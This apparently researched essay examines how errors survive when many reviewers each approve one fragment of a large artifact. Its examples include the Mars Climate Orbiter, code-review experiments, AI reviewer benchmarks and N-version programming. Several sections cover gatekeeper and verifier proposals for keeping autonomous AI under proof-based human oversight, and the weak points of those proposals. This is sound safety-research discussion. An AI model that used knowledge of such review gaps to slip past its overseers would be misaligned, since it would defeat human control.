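# How errors combine when thousands of reviewers each approve one fragment

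## Why large artifacts are reviewed in fragments

Fragment review is a method of checking an *artifact*, an object too large for one person to read. The organisers divide the artifact into *fragments*, give each fragment to a reviewer, and accept the whole once every fragment has a *sign-off*, the reviewer's recorded approval. Programmers review changes to large codebases in roughly this way, and some AI safety researchers want to check mathematical models of the world the same way.

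An artifact can be wrong even when every fragment looks right. A well-documented case is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that NASA launched in December 1998 and lost on 23 September 1999 while it was entering orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a mismatch of units between two pieces of work on the ground.

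The spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels, and sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array kept speeding them up. Small thrusters fired periodically so that the wheels could slow down, and each firing pushed the craft slightly off course. A ground program called SM_FORCES calculated the size of each push, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used its output file to work out the trajectory. The program gave its figures in pound-seconds, but the navigators took them to be newton-seconds, so they underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45, the number of newtons in a pound of force. The firings also came 10 to 14 times as often as they had expected, and the small errors built up over the nine-month flight. The last planned course correction aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above the planet. Estimates after the loss put the actual figure at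 57 km, and the craft could not survive below about 80 km.

Neither piece of work was unreasonable by itself. American engineers use pound-seconds, and newton-seconds are the normal metric unit. Someone who checked only the arithmetic in SM_FORCES, or only the trajectory software, could have approved that part in good conscience.

A reviewer can recognise a *local error* by reading a single fragment and its instructions, but can recognise an *interaction error* only by considering two or more fragments together. The units error could have been either, depending on how the software was divided among reviewers. If one reviewer gets SM_FORCES and another gets the trajectory software, with no further instructions, it is an interaction error because neither reviewer sees both units. If one reviewer gets both programs, it is local.

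Better instructions have the same effect as a different cut. NASA had a written interface specification under which the figures in the file had to be in newton-seconds. A reviewer with that document in one hand and SM_FORCES in the other could have found the fault without ever seeing the navigators' software. (This supposes that the program labelled its thruster figures. If they were bare numbers from the manufacturer, the reviewer would have needed the manufacturer's data sheet as well.)

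The error could have been found from one side, but people still missed it. The developers of SM_FORCES did not use the interface specification properly, and NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the program from end to end. In their second report, in March 2000, they added that checks of the individual module and later system-level checks of the navigation algorithms had both missed the error. During the flight the project had no mission systems engineer to connect the work on the spacecraft with the work on the ground. The navigators who flew the mission had taken no part in the design reviews or in testing the ground software.

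The investigators recommended that the people who would use the ground software for the orbiter's sister craft sign off on it. These users are sensible reviewers because they know something about the neighbouring fragment. The accident shows that such errors can get through checks at more than one level, though a single case can't show how common they are.

### Proofs that depend on human reading

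This matters to AI safety researchers because some proposals would add mathematical proof to the testing of AI systems, and someone would then have to check what the proof is about. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states precisely which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

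A safety proof holds only relative to the world model, so even a flawless proof misses any way of causing harm that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the model add up. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe over n steps. In the real world, the policy is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37 per cent, even though the proof is correct.

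People therefore have to judge the model and the specification, and the paper's rankings of possible approaches reflect this. Level 3 on its 0-to-5 scale for world models covers probabilistic models that human domain experts have audited in full, though an AI system may have written them. A higher level would derive the model from the laws of physics, which would rely less on expert opinion but require an immense amount of computation. Level 5 on its 0-to-7 scale for specifications covers specifications that an AI system has assembled from parts, where humans have audited every part. This is fragment review, and the level's definition does not address errors in how the parts fit together.

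Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their answer to the objection that the world is too complicated for any such model. They seem right, but explicit assumptions help only if somebody reads them and can tell when one is false.

### The Open Agency Architecture

The idea of dividing that reading among many people predates the guaranteed safe AI paper. In December 2022 its first author, David "davidad" Dalrymple, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which sketched a system in which AI services would draft a world model from scientific data and people would check the drafts. The human work would shrink to "something more like code review", together with comments in ordinary language. He did not expect any one person to understand the result,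 but he hypothesized that a collection of people could, in the sense that people understand existing science.

Reviewers then need a way to keep track of who has understood what. Davidad proposed version control, the kind of software programmers use to record every change to a set of files. His version would track edits to each piece of the model and the piece's review status among different people. It would also record where those people defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. Recording deference matters because if one expert approves a piece on the basis of another's approval, the two approvals reflect only one judgement.

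A second version-control system would hold people's preferences about outcomes. Those preferences refer to the world model, so they need adjusting whenever the model changes. A sign-off can therefore go out of date even when nobody has changed the fragment it belongs to.

Davidad raised the objection to his own plan that people judge formal statements badly even when these are only a few hundred lines long. He replied in part by citing Google's codebase, which he described as several billion lines long and highly reliable, with every line reviewed by at least three people. The example shows that an organisation can collect sign-offs on a vast scale. It is weaker evidence that sign-offs produce reliability, because Google also tests its code and runs it every day, and daily use exposes faults that reviewers missed. A world model for a system that nobody has yet deployed has not been tested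 in this way.

### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

Dalrymple took these ideas to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as director of a £59 million research programme, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. In the programme's founding thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a gatekeeper, his term for a set of AI tools that would let an autonomous AI system operate only with a proof that it stays within agreed limits. Some AI models would draw on scientific papers, data and conversations with scientists to propose patches (small edits) to a world model, and others would propose patches to the specification. All the patches would go into a version-control system, "with human auditing and code review of all patches". Dalrymple wrote that teams of people had to audit the mathematical models because these would be the "root of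 trust" for everything proved about the AI system.

One of his sample specifications allows at most a one in ten thousand probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. To judge whether that specification is adequate, a reviewer needs the definition of harm, the model of the surroundings and the limit itself, which could easily be in three separate fragments.

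Dalrymple also wanted models from different fields to connect, and gave the example of a lockdown changing electricity demand. An epidemiologist could approve a sound model of the epidemic and an engineer a sound model of the grid, even though the link between the two is missing or has the wrong sign. This would be the same problem the orbiter had. The thesis lists as an open question whether safety proofs for components can yield a safety proof for the whole system.

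The programme has since changed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier AI had improved faster than he expected. He had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop AI systems for the gatekeeper, but now thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. He stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed, and widened the programme's mathematical toolkit to cover software and hardware verification, as well as human oversight of AI-run research.

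The new thesis followed in May 2026, under a new director. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million meant for fine-tuning AI models went to the toolkit, and that the programme cancelled its separate machine-learning area. The 2024 plan was to build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now considers a timely agreement less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

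Ammann worries about how fast AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) now produce work. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. No team of readers can keep up with many such agents. Under her plan, the agents would supply proofs along with their work, and a proof checker, a small program that tests each step mechanically, would spare people from reading the proofs. Trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people would audit these with tools that point out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If this succeeds, a small human team could audit the work of a much larger number of agents. The programme pursuing this goal is due to finish at the end of 2027, and no one has yet demonstrated it.

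Human review was the root of trust in 2024 and still is in 2026. In the first thesis, teams of experts read every patch with help from AI "copilots", whereas in the second a few people oversee a fleet of AIs, so directing their attention to where it is most needed matters more. Concentrating trust reduces the amount of reading, but it also makes a missed error more harmful, because every proof that relies on a faulty assumption inherits the fault.

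Whether a specification needs to be split up for review depends largely on its length. Davidad hoped in 2022 that the best formal descriptions might be "shockingly compact". If so, one careful person could read a whole specification. That is plausible for a firewall, his leading candidate for a first demonstration in 2025, but much less so for an electricity grid or an epidemic.

### From the cut to the whole

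Fragment review differs in detail from one setting to another, but the order of work is much the same.

1. Cut. Someone divides the artifact and writes instructions for each fragment. This decides which errors will be local and which will be interaction errors, usually before anyone knows what the errors are.
2. Review. A reviewer reads one fragment with its instructions and either signs off or objects.
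3. Repeat. Other reviewers may judge the same fragment. Somebody should also look at it again when it changes, or when something it depends on changes.
4. Combine. A *joining step* turns the approved fragments, or the verdicts on them, into an approved whole. The simplest rule is to accept the artifact when every fragment has a sign-off.
5. Check the whole. A *whole-level check* is a test or review of the assembled artifact, such as the end-to-end test that SM_FORCES apparently never had. The Open Agency Architecture included one as well: some of its AI services would search for sequences of events that the model allows and that people would find very surprising.

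Many organisations do the first four steps but little of the fifth, or leave it to the product's users. This raises the question of what a complete set of sign-offs establishes.

A full set of approvals shows that, for each fragment, at least one person judged that it met its instructions. The artifact will do its job only if those judgements are correct and fragments that meet their instructions also work together. More careful reviewing makes the judgements more reliable but may not help the fragments work together. For example, if the instructions for SM_FORCES had been to calculate the push correctly, without naming a unit, and those for the trajectory software had been to calculate the course correctly from a push in newton-seconds, two perfect reviewers would have approved both programs, and Mars Climate Orbiter would still have come in at 57 km.

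## What one reviewer catches in one fragment

Reviewers sometimes miss errors that are in plain view. A reviewer's *detection rate* is the probability of noticing an error that is visible in the material shown. Measuring it requires knowing which errors the material contains, and ordinary review records leave out the errors that everyone overlooked. Researchers therefore plant errors in code before giving it to reviewers, or use old code whose faults have since been discovered.

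In a 2015 paper from Microsoft, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reported that only about 15 per cent of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. This figure is often quoted, but as Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out, it is a share of comments, whereas a detection rate is a share of defects. A reviewer who finds all three bugs in a program and also leaves 17 remarks about naming and layout scores 15 per cent on Microsoft's measure, while one who finds one bug out of ten and writes nothing else scores 100 per cent.

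Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from 32 industrial and student reviews. They found that 75 per cent had no effect on what the program visibly did, but fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. They also repeat an older estimate that reviews catch 60 per cent of a product's defects. Unlike the 75 per cent figure, this is a detection rate, but it describes reviewing as a whole, often with several readers, while fragment review depends on what one person finds in one piece.

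### Errors in plain view

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a Java program that covered five files of 44 to 63 lines each. Unknown to the participants, two of the files each contained a planted bug. One file calculated discounts. According to a comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10 per cent off, but the code left out level 2. The other file calculated shipping costs, and a missing `break` statement made the program continue from the British rate into the default one, so British customers paid double.

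Of the 106 reviewers, 52 found the discount bug, 50 found the shipping bug and 30 found neither. About half missed each bug even though the files were short and, for the discount bug, the right answer appeared a few lines above the wrong one.

The order of the files mattered for at least one of the bugs. Some participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the others saw the reverse. When the discount file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers found its bug (61 per cent), against 18 of 50 (36 per cent) when it came last. Reviewers also found the shipping bug more often when its file came first, but that difference was smaller (52 against 43 per cent) and could easily be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters of them thought position had made no difference to them.

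Fregnan and colleagues also studied 219,476 pull requests (bundles of changes that a programmer submits for review) from 138 open-source projects. Files that came later in a pull request drew fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the changes and for test files, which reviewers tend to comment on less. Someone who reviews a single short file avoids this problem, but someone who reviews twenty fragments in one sitting may not, because the twentieth fragment comes late in the sitting, much as the last file comes late in a pull request.

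Security flaws are no easier to catch. Thirty developers hired to review a small web application by hand each missed at least one of its seven known vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were of three well-known types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input field. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of what looks like skill may be a greater readiness to report problems.

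Instructions also make a difference. In another experiment, many developers who had overlooked a common vulnerability could find it once they were explicitly told it was there. Familiarity with the code matters too. According to the Microsoft paper, as quoted by Entropic Thoughts, code authors found only 33 per cent of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the codebase, but about 67 per cent by the reviewer's third review of it. A useful comment doesn't necessarily identify a defect, as the 15 per cent figure suggests. Still, the finding is a reason to keep sending the same part of a large artifact to the same reviewers rather than to whoever is free.

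### Small changes and large ones

Both of Fregnan's bugs were local errors. Code reviewers also face *delocalised defects*, which are impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code. In a series of papers from 2000 to 2003, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood argued that object-oriented programming had made such defects more common, because it scatters the code for one task over many places. They devised a reading technique to help reviewers catch these defects, but in their experiments it had no significant effect on the share of defects that reviewers found. In a later experiment by other researchers, reviewers who used the technique found more defects per hour.

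The most informative experiment on what one reviewer catches comes from *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019). Fifty people completed it, 46 of them professional developers. Each reviewed one small and two large changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had contributed to. The researchers had added bugs to all three changes. They asked participants to look only for correctness errors and to report anything suspicious, even if they were unsure. The median participant took 84 minutes.

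The small change, which let users rearrange the columns in jEdit's file browser, contains a good example of a delocalised defect. A method called `columnMoved` takes two numbers, the column's old position and then its new one, but the line that calls it, in a different file, passes the new position first. A reviewer has to compare the call with the method to find the fault, because neither shows the order used in the other.

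The same change also contained two off-by-one errors. Before moving a column, the method checks that each position is within the permitted range, but the limits in that check are wrong by one. A reviewer can see this by reading only the method.

Whether the swapped arguments are an interaction error depends on who reads what, as with the orbiter's units. Here every reviewer had both places on the same web page, so the experiment measures how well people connect two places that they can both see. The results for the three changes were as follows. (The rates for local and delocalised defects follow from the averages that Baum and colleagues report.)

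| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Known defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Of these, delocalised | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average review time | 8.5 min | 24 min | 27 min |
| Detection rate, all defects | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Detection rate, local defects | 50% | 35% | 41% |
| Detection rate, delocalised defects | 76% | 35% | 21% |

In the small change, reviewers caught the swapped arguments more often than the off-by-one errors. Having to connect two places can make a defect hard to find among several hundred lines, but evidently not when both places are among 31 lines.

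The rates for different changes are hard to compare because each change had a different mix of easy and difficult bugs. Baum and colleagues therefore planted the same kind of error, a pair of swapped arguments, once in the small change and twice in change A. In the small change, 38 of 50 reviewers (76 per cent) found it. In change A, between 32 and 40 per cent did, depending on which of the two swaps it was and whether they reviewed change A before or after change B. Of the 25 people who had change A as their first large review, ten caught the swap in the small change but missed the first one in change A, and nobody did the reverse.

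The reason is less clear. The researchers suspected that a large change overloads the reader's mind, but they could not rule out that people tried less hard or read faster. Reading speed is a plausible cause, since the averages work out at about 16 seconds per line for the small change, 7 for change B and only 3 for change A (which contained a lot of code that had merely moved). An organisation that cuts a large artifact into small fragments and then expects people to rush through them may lose much of the benefit. Fatigue probably explains little. The small change always came first, when participants were fresh, but the swapped arguments in change A were about as hard to find in the first large review as in the second.

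Working memory, the short-term store that people use while processing information, played some part. Forty-five participants took a test in which they had to remember a series of letters while doing arithmetic between letters. Baum and colleagues compared the scores with the number of defects each person found, using Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.24 for delocalised defects and −0.01 for local ones. A good working memory seemed to help people find delocalised defects, but some people with high scores found few.

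The researchers suggest sending changes that are likely to contain delocalised defects to reviewers with more working memory. Giving reviewers more time might be simpler. Review time correlated with the number of delocalised defects found at 0.44, almost twice the correlation for working memory, but this may be partly because more diligent reviewers both take longer and find more.

Baum and colleagues also varied the order in which the parts of a large change appeared, either keeping related parts together or scattering them. More participants found the scattered order complicated, but the experiment showed no reliable effect on how many defects they found per hour. The task was demanding and many people dropped out, so the groups were smaller than planned.

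### One change cut in two

Baum and colleagues compared separate changes of different sizes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct test of cutting so far, in which a single change was split in two. The 28 participants were professional developers, doctoral students and master's students. They first got to know the program, a small arcade game of about 3,000 lines, by adding three features to it.

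The change under review covered about 100 lines in seven files and did two unrelated jobs. It gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour, and it moved a method that all the enemies shared into a common parent class. Half of the participants received the change as one pull request, and the other half received it as two, one for each job. The researchers had injected three bugs.

| | One combined pull request | Two separate pull requests |
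|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 14 | 14 |
| Bugs found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 14 min | 13 min |

Cutting the change did not help people find bugs. The difference of three is well within chance, and so is the difference in review time. The drop in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but there were only seven false alarms altogether, and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so the finding is suggestive and needs repeating. A change of 100 lines may also have been too small for a cut to make much difference. The large changes in Baum's experiment were two to five times as long.

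Screen recordings may explain the false alarms. Participants with two pull requests opened files that the change referred to, and many followed chains of method calls through the program. Those with the combined pull request explored less. One of them objected that only one class used a certain method, when the other enemy classes, in neighbouring files, used it too.

Every participant in this experiment saw all the pieces. Those with two pull requests reviewed both, and everyone could open any file in the project. Di Biase and colleagues therefore tested two ways of presenting the same material to one person. They did not test one person approving the new enemy behaviour and another approving the shared method, with neither seeing the other's half. If the separate pull requests led to fewer false alarms because reviewers looked around the project more, the benefit would probably shrink for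 reviewers who cannot look beyond their own fragment.

### AI reviewers

An organisation with thousands of fragments to check could give many of them to AI systems. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how many known bugs such systems catch. They traced real bugs in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that had introduced them, then had AI reviewers examine those pull requests. The best systems were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, instructed to go back over their first review and look for what they had missed. Each detected about 33 per cent of the 174 bugs. On the most serious bugs, their detection rates were 46 and 49 per cent.

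Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewing tool from Google, caught 8 per cent of the bugs, although the AI models that graded the reviews rated 78 per cent of its comments as useful. A reviewer can therefore make mostly useful comments and still miss most of the bugs, which is the reverse of the problem with Microsoft's 15 per cent.

These rates are not directly comparable with those for people. Every bug in the collection had already got past whatever review the project gave it, so bugs that human reviewers caught are left out. Most of the systems worked only from the changed lines and a description, and could not run the code or look anything up. GPT-5.2 dates from 2025, and newer models with better tools may well do better. However, the rates may also be too high, because the bugs and their fixes are public and some may have been in the models' training data.

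The important question for fragment review is how well AI reviewers catch errors that span components. Pereira and colleagues' test included 19 bugs involving interfaces, integration or whole-system behaviour. GPT-5.2 caught 30 per cent of them and GPT-5-mini 37 per cent, about the same as for ordinary logic errors, but 19 bugs are too few to show whether the rates differ. The researchers also excluded any bug where the code that needed fixing came from more than one pull request, so the test would have left out many bugs that arise where two separately reviewed changes meet.

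Two other tests sort issues by where the evidence for them lies. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, compared the comments of eight models with those of human reviewers on 100 pull requests. No model matched more than 31 per cent of the issues the human reviewers raised. Kumar grouped the pull requests by whether the evidence was in the changed lines, elsewhere in the same file or in other files, and gave each review a score from 0 to 1 that rewarded matches and penalised invented problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.18, 0.22 and 0.17 on the three groups, and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.21, 0.20 and 0.12. The models did poorly on all three groups, and only some did clearly worse across files. These figures don't support Kumar's description of performance on cross-file issues as near zero.

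More surprisingly, Kumar found that all eight models did worse overall when they received surrounding code as well as the changed lines. Sonnet's score on issues that depended on the rest of the file fell from 0.22 to 0.10, even though the added code was meant to help with those issues. Scores on cross-file issues hardly changed. Kumar argues that the extra text distracts the models from the changed lines, which is plausible, but Kumar did not test this separately.

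*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,505 issues from 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. Experienced engineers checked each issue and recorded how much a reviewer would need to see to raise it. For 754 issues, or half, the changed passage was enough. Another 518 required the rest of the file, and 233 (15 per cent) required other files or the description of the pull request. The true share of cross-file problems could be higher, because the list contains only issues that some person or AI model noticed.

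In that test GPT-5.2 found 47 per cent of the issues from the changes alone, but only 7 per cent of its comments matched an issue on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 43 per cent, with 9 per cent of its comments matching. When Sonnet worked as an agent that could explore the codebase, 40 per cent of its comments matched, but it found only 10 per cent of the issues. At best, automatically retrieving related code made almost no difference to how many issues either model found, and with one retrieval method both found fewer. The detection rates are probably too high, because these same models helped to produce the list.

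A reviewer that objects to nearly everything is a poor source of approvals, because a person must work through the objections. One that rarely objects will approve most faulty fragments. Either could be a useful assistant, but its approval would be weak evidence that a fragment is sound.

### What small fragments gain and lose

Reviewers give small fragments more attention per line, which was associated with a much higher detection rate in Baum's experiment. But splitting the work can send the two halves of a delocalised defect to different reviewers. The swapped arguments allow a rough estimate of how the gain compares with this loss.

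Suppose that one reviewer of a large change catches such an error 36 per cent of the time, and that one reviewer of a small fragment catches it 76 per cent of the time if the fragment contains both the call and the method, and never if the cut separates them. Let *q* be the share of these errors for which the cut keeps both halves together. The detection rate after cutting is 0.76*q*, which is greater than 0.36 only if *q* is above about 0.47. If the cut separates more than roughly half of the pairs, reviewers catch fewer of these errors than they would if the change were left whole. The threshold is only illustrative, because the numbers come from one experiment with a handful of planted bugs. It also leaves out local errors, which reviewers catch more often when they can give each fragment more attention, wherever the cut falls.

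The organisers can raise *q* by dividing the work so that few connections run between fragments, for example by keeping a method together with the code that calls it. This is difficult when hundreds of places call the same method. The instructions could then state that `columnMoved` takes the old position first, so that the reviewer of a call could catch the swap on their own, much as NASA's interface specification could have exposed the orbiter's units error.

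## How missed errors add up across fragments and repeated reviews

Organisers often have several people review the same fragment, because one reviewer may catch an error that another misses. This helps less when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The simplest calculation assumes that their misses are independent, meaning that an error missed by one reviewer is no more likely than any other error to be missed by the next.

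Suppose an artifact has *N* fragments with an average of *d* local errors in each, and reviewers have a detection rate of *p*. An error then gets past one reviewer with probability 1 − *p*, and past *k* independent reviewers with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If someone fixes everything the reviewers find, without adding new errors, the expected number left is

*N* × *d* × (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose 10,000 fragments contain 2,000 local errors, so that *d* is 0.2, and each review detects 60 per cent of the errors present, about the rate Baum's reviewers achieved on their smallest change. One review of each fragment leaves 800 errors, three leave 128 and five leave about 20. Bringing the expected number below one takes nine reviews of every fragment, or 90,000 in all.

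Small risks in each fragment add up too. If every fragment has a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound after review, ten of the 10,000 will be faulty on average, and the chance that none is faulty is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005. For a 95 per cent chance that the whole artifact is free of local errors, each fragment's chance of containing one can be no more than about one in 200,000. The bound that Dalrymple and colleagues calculate for a safety proof shrinks as the number of time steps grows, for the same reason.

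The average of ten faulty fragments holds whether or not the faults are related, but the 0.00005 chance of a clean artifact is correct only if they are unrelated. If one author misunderstood something and wrote fifty fragments on that basis, the faults are clustered. Clustering makes a clean artifact more likely, but an artifact that isn't clean will tend to have more faults.

### When some errors are harder to see

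Some errors are harder to notice than others, and Baum's reviewers found even the same kind of mistake harder to spot in a large change than in a small one. Suppose each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of catching any given error in one half of the 2,000 and a 30 per cent chance in the other half. The average detection rate is still 60 per cent, but repeated reviews leave many more errors undetected than they would if all errors were equally easy to catch. Even more remain in the long run if a tenth of the errors are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because all of them share a misconception, and each reviewer catches two-thirds of the rest.

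| Reviews of each fragment | Errors left if all are equally hard | Errors left if half are easy and half hard | Errors left if a tenth are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 320 | 500 | 400 |
| 3 | 128 | 344 | 267 |
| 5 | 20 | 168 | 207 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 28 | 200 |

A single round of review gives the same result in all three cases, so an organisation that measures only its average detection rate can't tell which case it is in. The cases differ in the second round. With easy and hard errors, 700 of the 800 survivors are hard ones, so the second reviewers catch only 300 of the 800, or 38 per cent. They are as able as the first reviewers, but the remaining errors are harder to find on average. These formulas leave out interaction errors, which would add to all the figures in the table.

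The general result follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard theorem about averages. Let *m* be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular error. After *k* reviews, the expected share of errors left is the average of *m*ᵏ. For two or more reviews, this is at least as large as the *k*th power of the average *m*, and the two are equal only if every error is equally hard to catch. For two reviews, the difference is the variance of *m*. In the example with easy and hard errors, the average of *m* is 0.4 and its variance is 0.09, so the share left is 0.4² + 0.09 = 0.25. That is 500 errors, compared with 320 if every error were equally hard to catch.

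Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the corresponding result for N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write the same program and the system uses the majority answer. They showed that the programs fail independently only if programmers are equally likely to mishandle every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications. In one hypothetical but plausible case, each program failed on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. Getting the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but it took seventeen when some inputs were harder than others.

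Reviewers who have never met can therefore have correlated misses, because some errors are harder to detect than others. Differences between reviewers do not cause this problem if the organisers assign them at random. A mix of sharp and careless reviewers with an average detection rate of 60 per cent leaves as many errors, on average, as a group in which every reviewer has a 60 per cent detection rate.

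Reviewers with different strengths can even miss fewer errors together than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose the second reviewer is the opposite of the first, and catches 30 per cent of the errors that the first finds easy and 90 per cent of those that the first finds hard. Both then miss any given error with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, which leaves 140 errors out of 2,000. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, shows that developing programs by diverse methods makes it less likely that several will fail at once.

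### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million randomly generated test cases and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

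Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the program had to use. More than one programmer checking whether three points lie on a straight line remembered the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the one where it is 180 degrees. All of the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so one university's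 teaching does not explain them. Experience did not prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers complained that critics had described their work inaccurately. They had originally rejected independence only for this one problem, and had said that other programs might behave differently.

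The experiment measured mistakes in writing programs, not in reviewing them, but the cosine fault suggests how the two are connected. Someone who believes that cosines can safely replace angles will probably approve code that relies on that belief. If four of the 27 programmers hold it, a second reviewer gives reasonable protection against that fault, but less against misconceptions that nearly everyone shares.

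### Adding more reviewers

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, varied the number of reviewers on a real project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switch's software. Over 18 months the researchers randomly assigned each piece of code, about 300 lines on average, to a team of one, two or four reviewers, and sent some pieces to two separate teams. Reviewers read the code alone and then met its author to agree on a list of defects.

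In the 88 inspections, single reviewers found fewer defects than pairs, so the researchers dropped the single-reviewer arrangement after seven inspections. Four reviewers found no more defects than two did, and splitting four people into two pairs didn't help either.

The third and fourth reviewers seem to have found defects that the first two missed. When reading alone, members of four-person teams found as many defects each as members of pairs, and colleagues rarely found the same ones. Four such reviewers should therefore have found nearly twice as many as two. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams, in their meetings, rejected more suspected defects, some of which may have been real.

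Random variation may also have hidden a benefit. The inspections found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, or only three or four in a typical piece of code. When the researchers simulated the experiment to see how small a difference it could detect, they assumed 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines. Unless reviewers missed more than three-quarters of the defects, the real experiment was less sensitive than the simulated one.

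A follow-up analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), found that the reviewers, the author and the piece of code explained much more of the variation in defects found than the structure of the process did. Allowing for these differences did not change the original results. Together, the two papers make a fair case for a second reviewer but leave the value of a third and fourth uncertain.

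Larger groups could also make each reviewer less careful. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and the classic evidence is an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Participants listened over an intercom as someone apparently had a seizure. Some 85 per cent of those who believed nobody else could hear reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening.

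A similar effect among reviewers could cancel the benefit of a second review. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors alone but only 37 per cent when they know a colleague will also check, two reviewers miss about as many errors as one. Porter's reviewers showed no sign of this, since they individually found as much in teams of four as in pairs. But they had to discuss the code together afterwards, which may have kept them attentive. A reviewer who gives the fifth sign-off on one of thousands of fragments has less reason to worry about looking careless.

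### Seeing what others have said

In most code-review tools, later reviewers can read earlier reviewers' comments. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether this narrows their attention by asking 85 developers to review one of two changes to a Java program. Some saw a comment from a supposed earlier reviewer that pointed out a bug. The researchers checked whether the developers found a second bug of the same kind and another of a different kind.

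In one change, the comment warned that the program would crash if a method received an empty value, a problem that reviewers seldom look for. Of the 21 reviewers who saw the comment, 13 found the other bug of this kind, compared with only 2 of the 17 who had not seen it. In the other change, the comment pointed out a logic mistake in an unusual case. Reviewers usually look for such mistakes anyway, and the comment made no significant difference.

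The comments also did not significantly reduce the number of people who found the other kind of bug. Spadini and colleagues conclude that visible comments work as helpful reminders. That is reasonable for the uncommon bug, where the effect was large. The evidence that comments do not distract reviewers is weaker. Of the reviewers who read the warning about empty values, 14 of 21 found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of 17 who did not see the warning. This difference could easily be chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a real drop.

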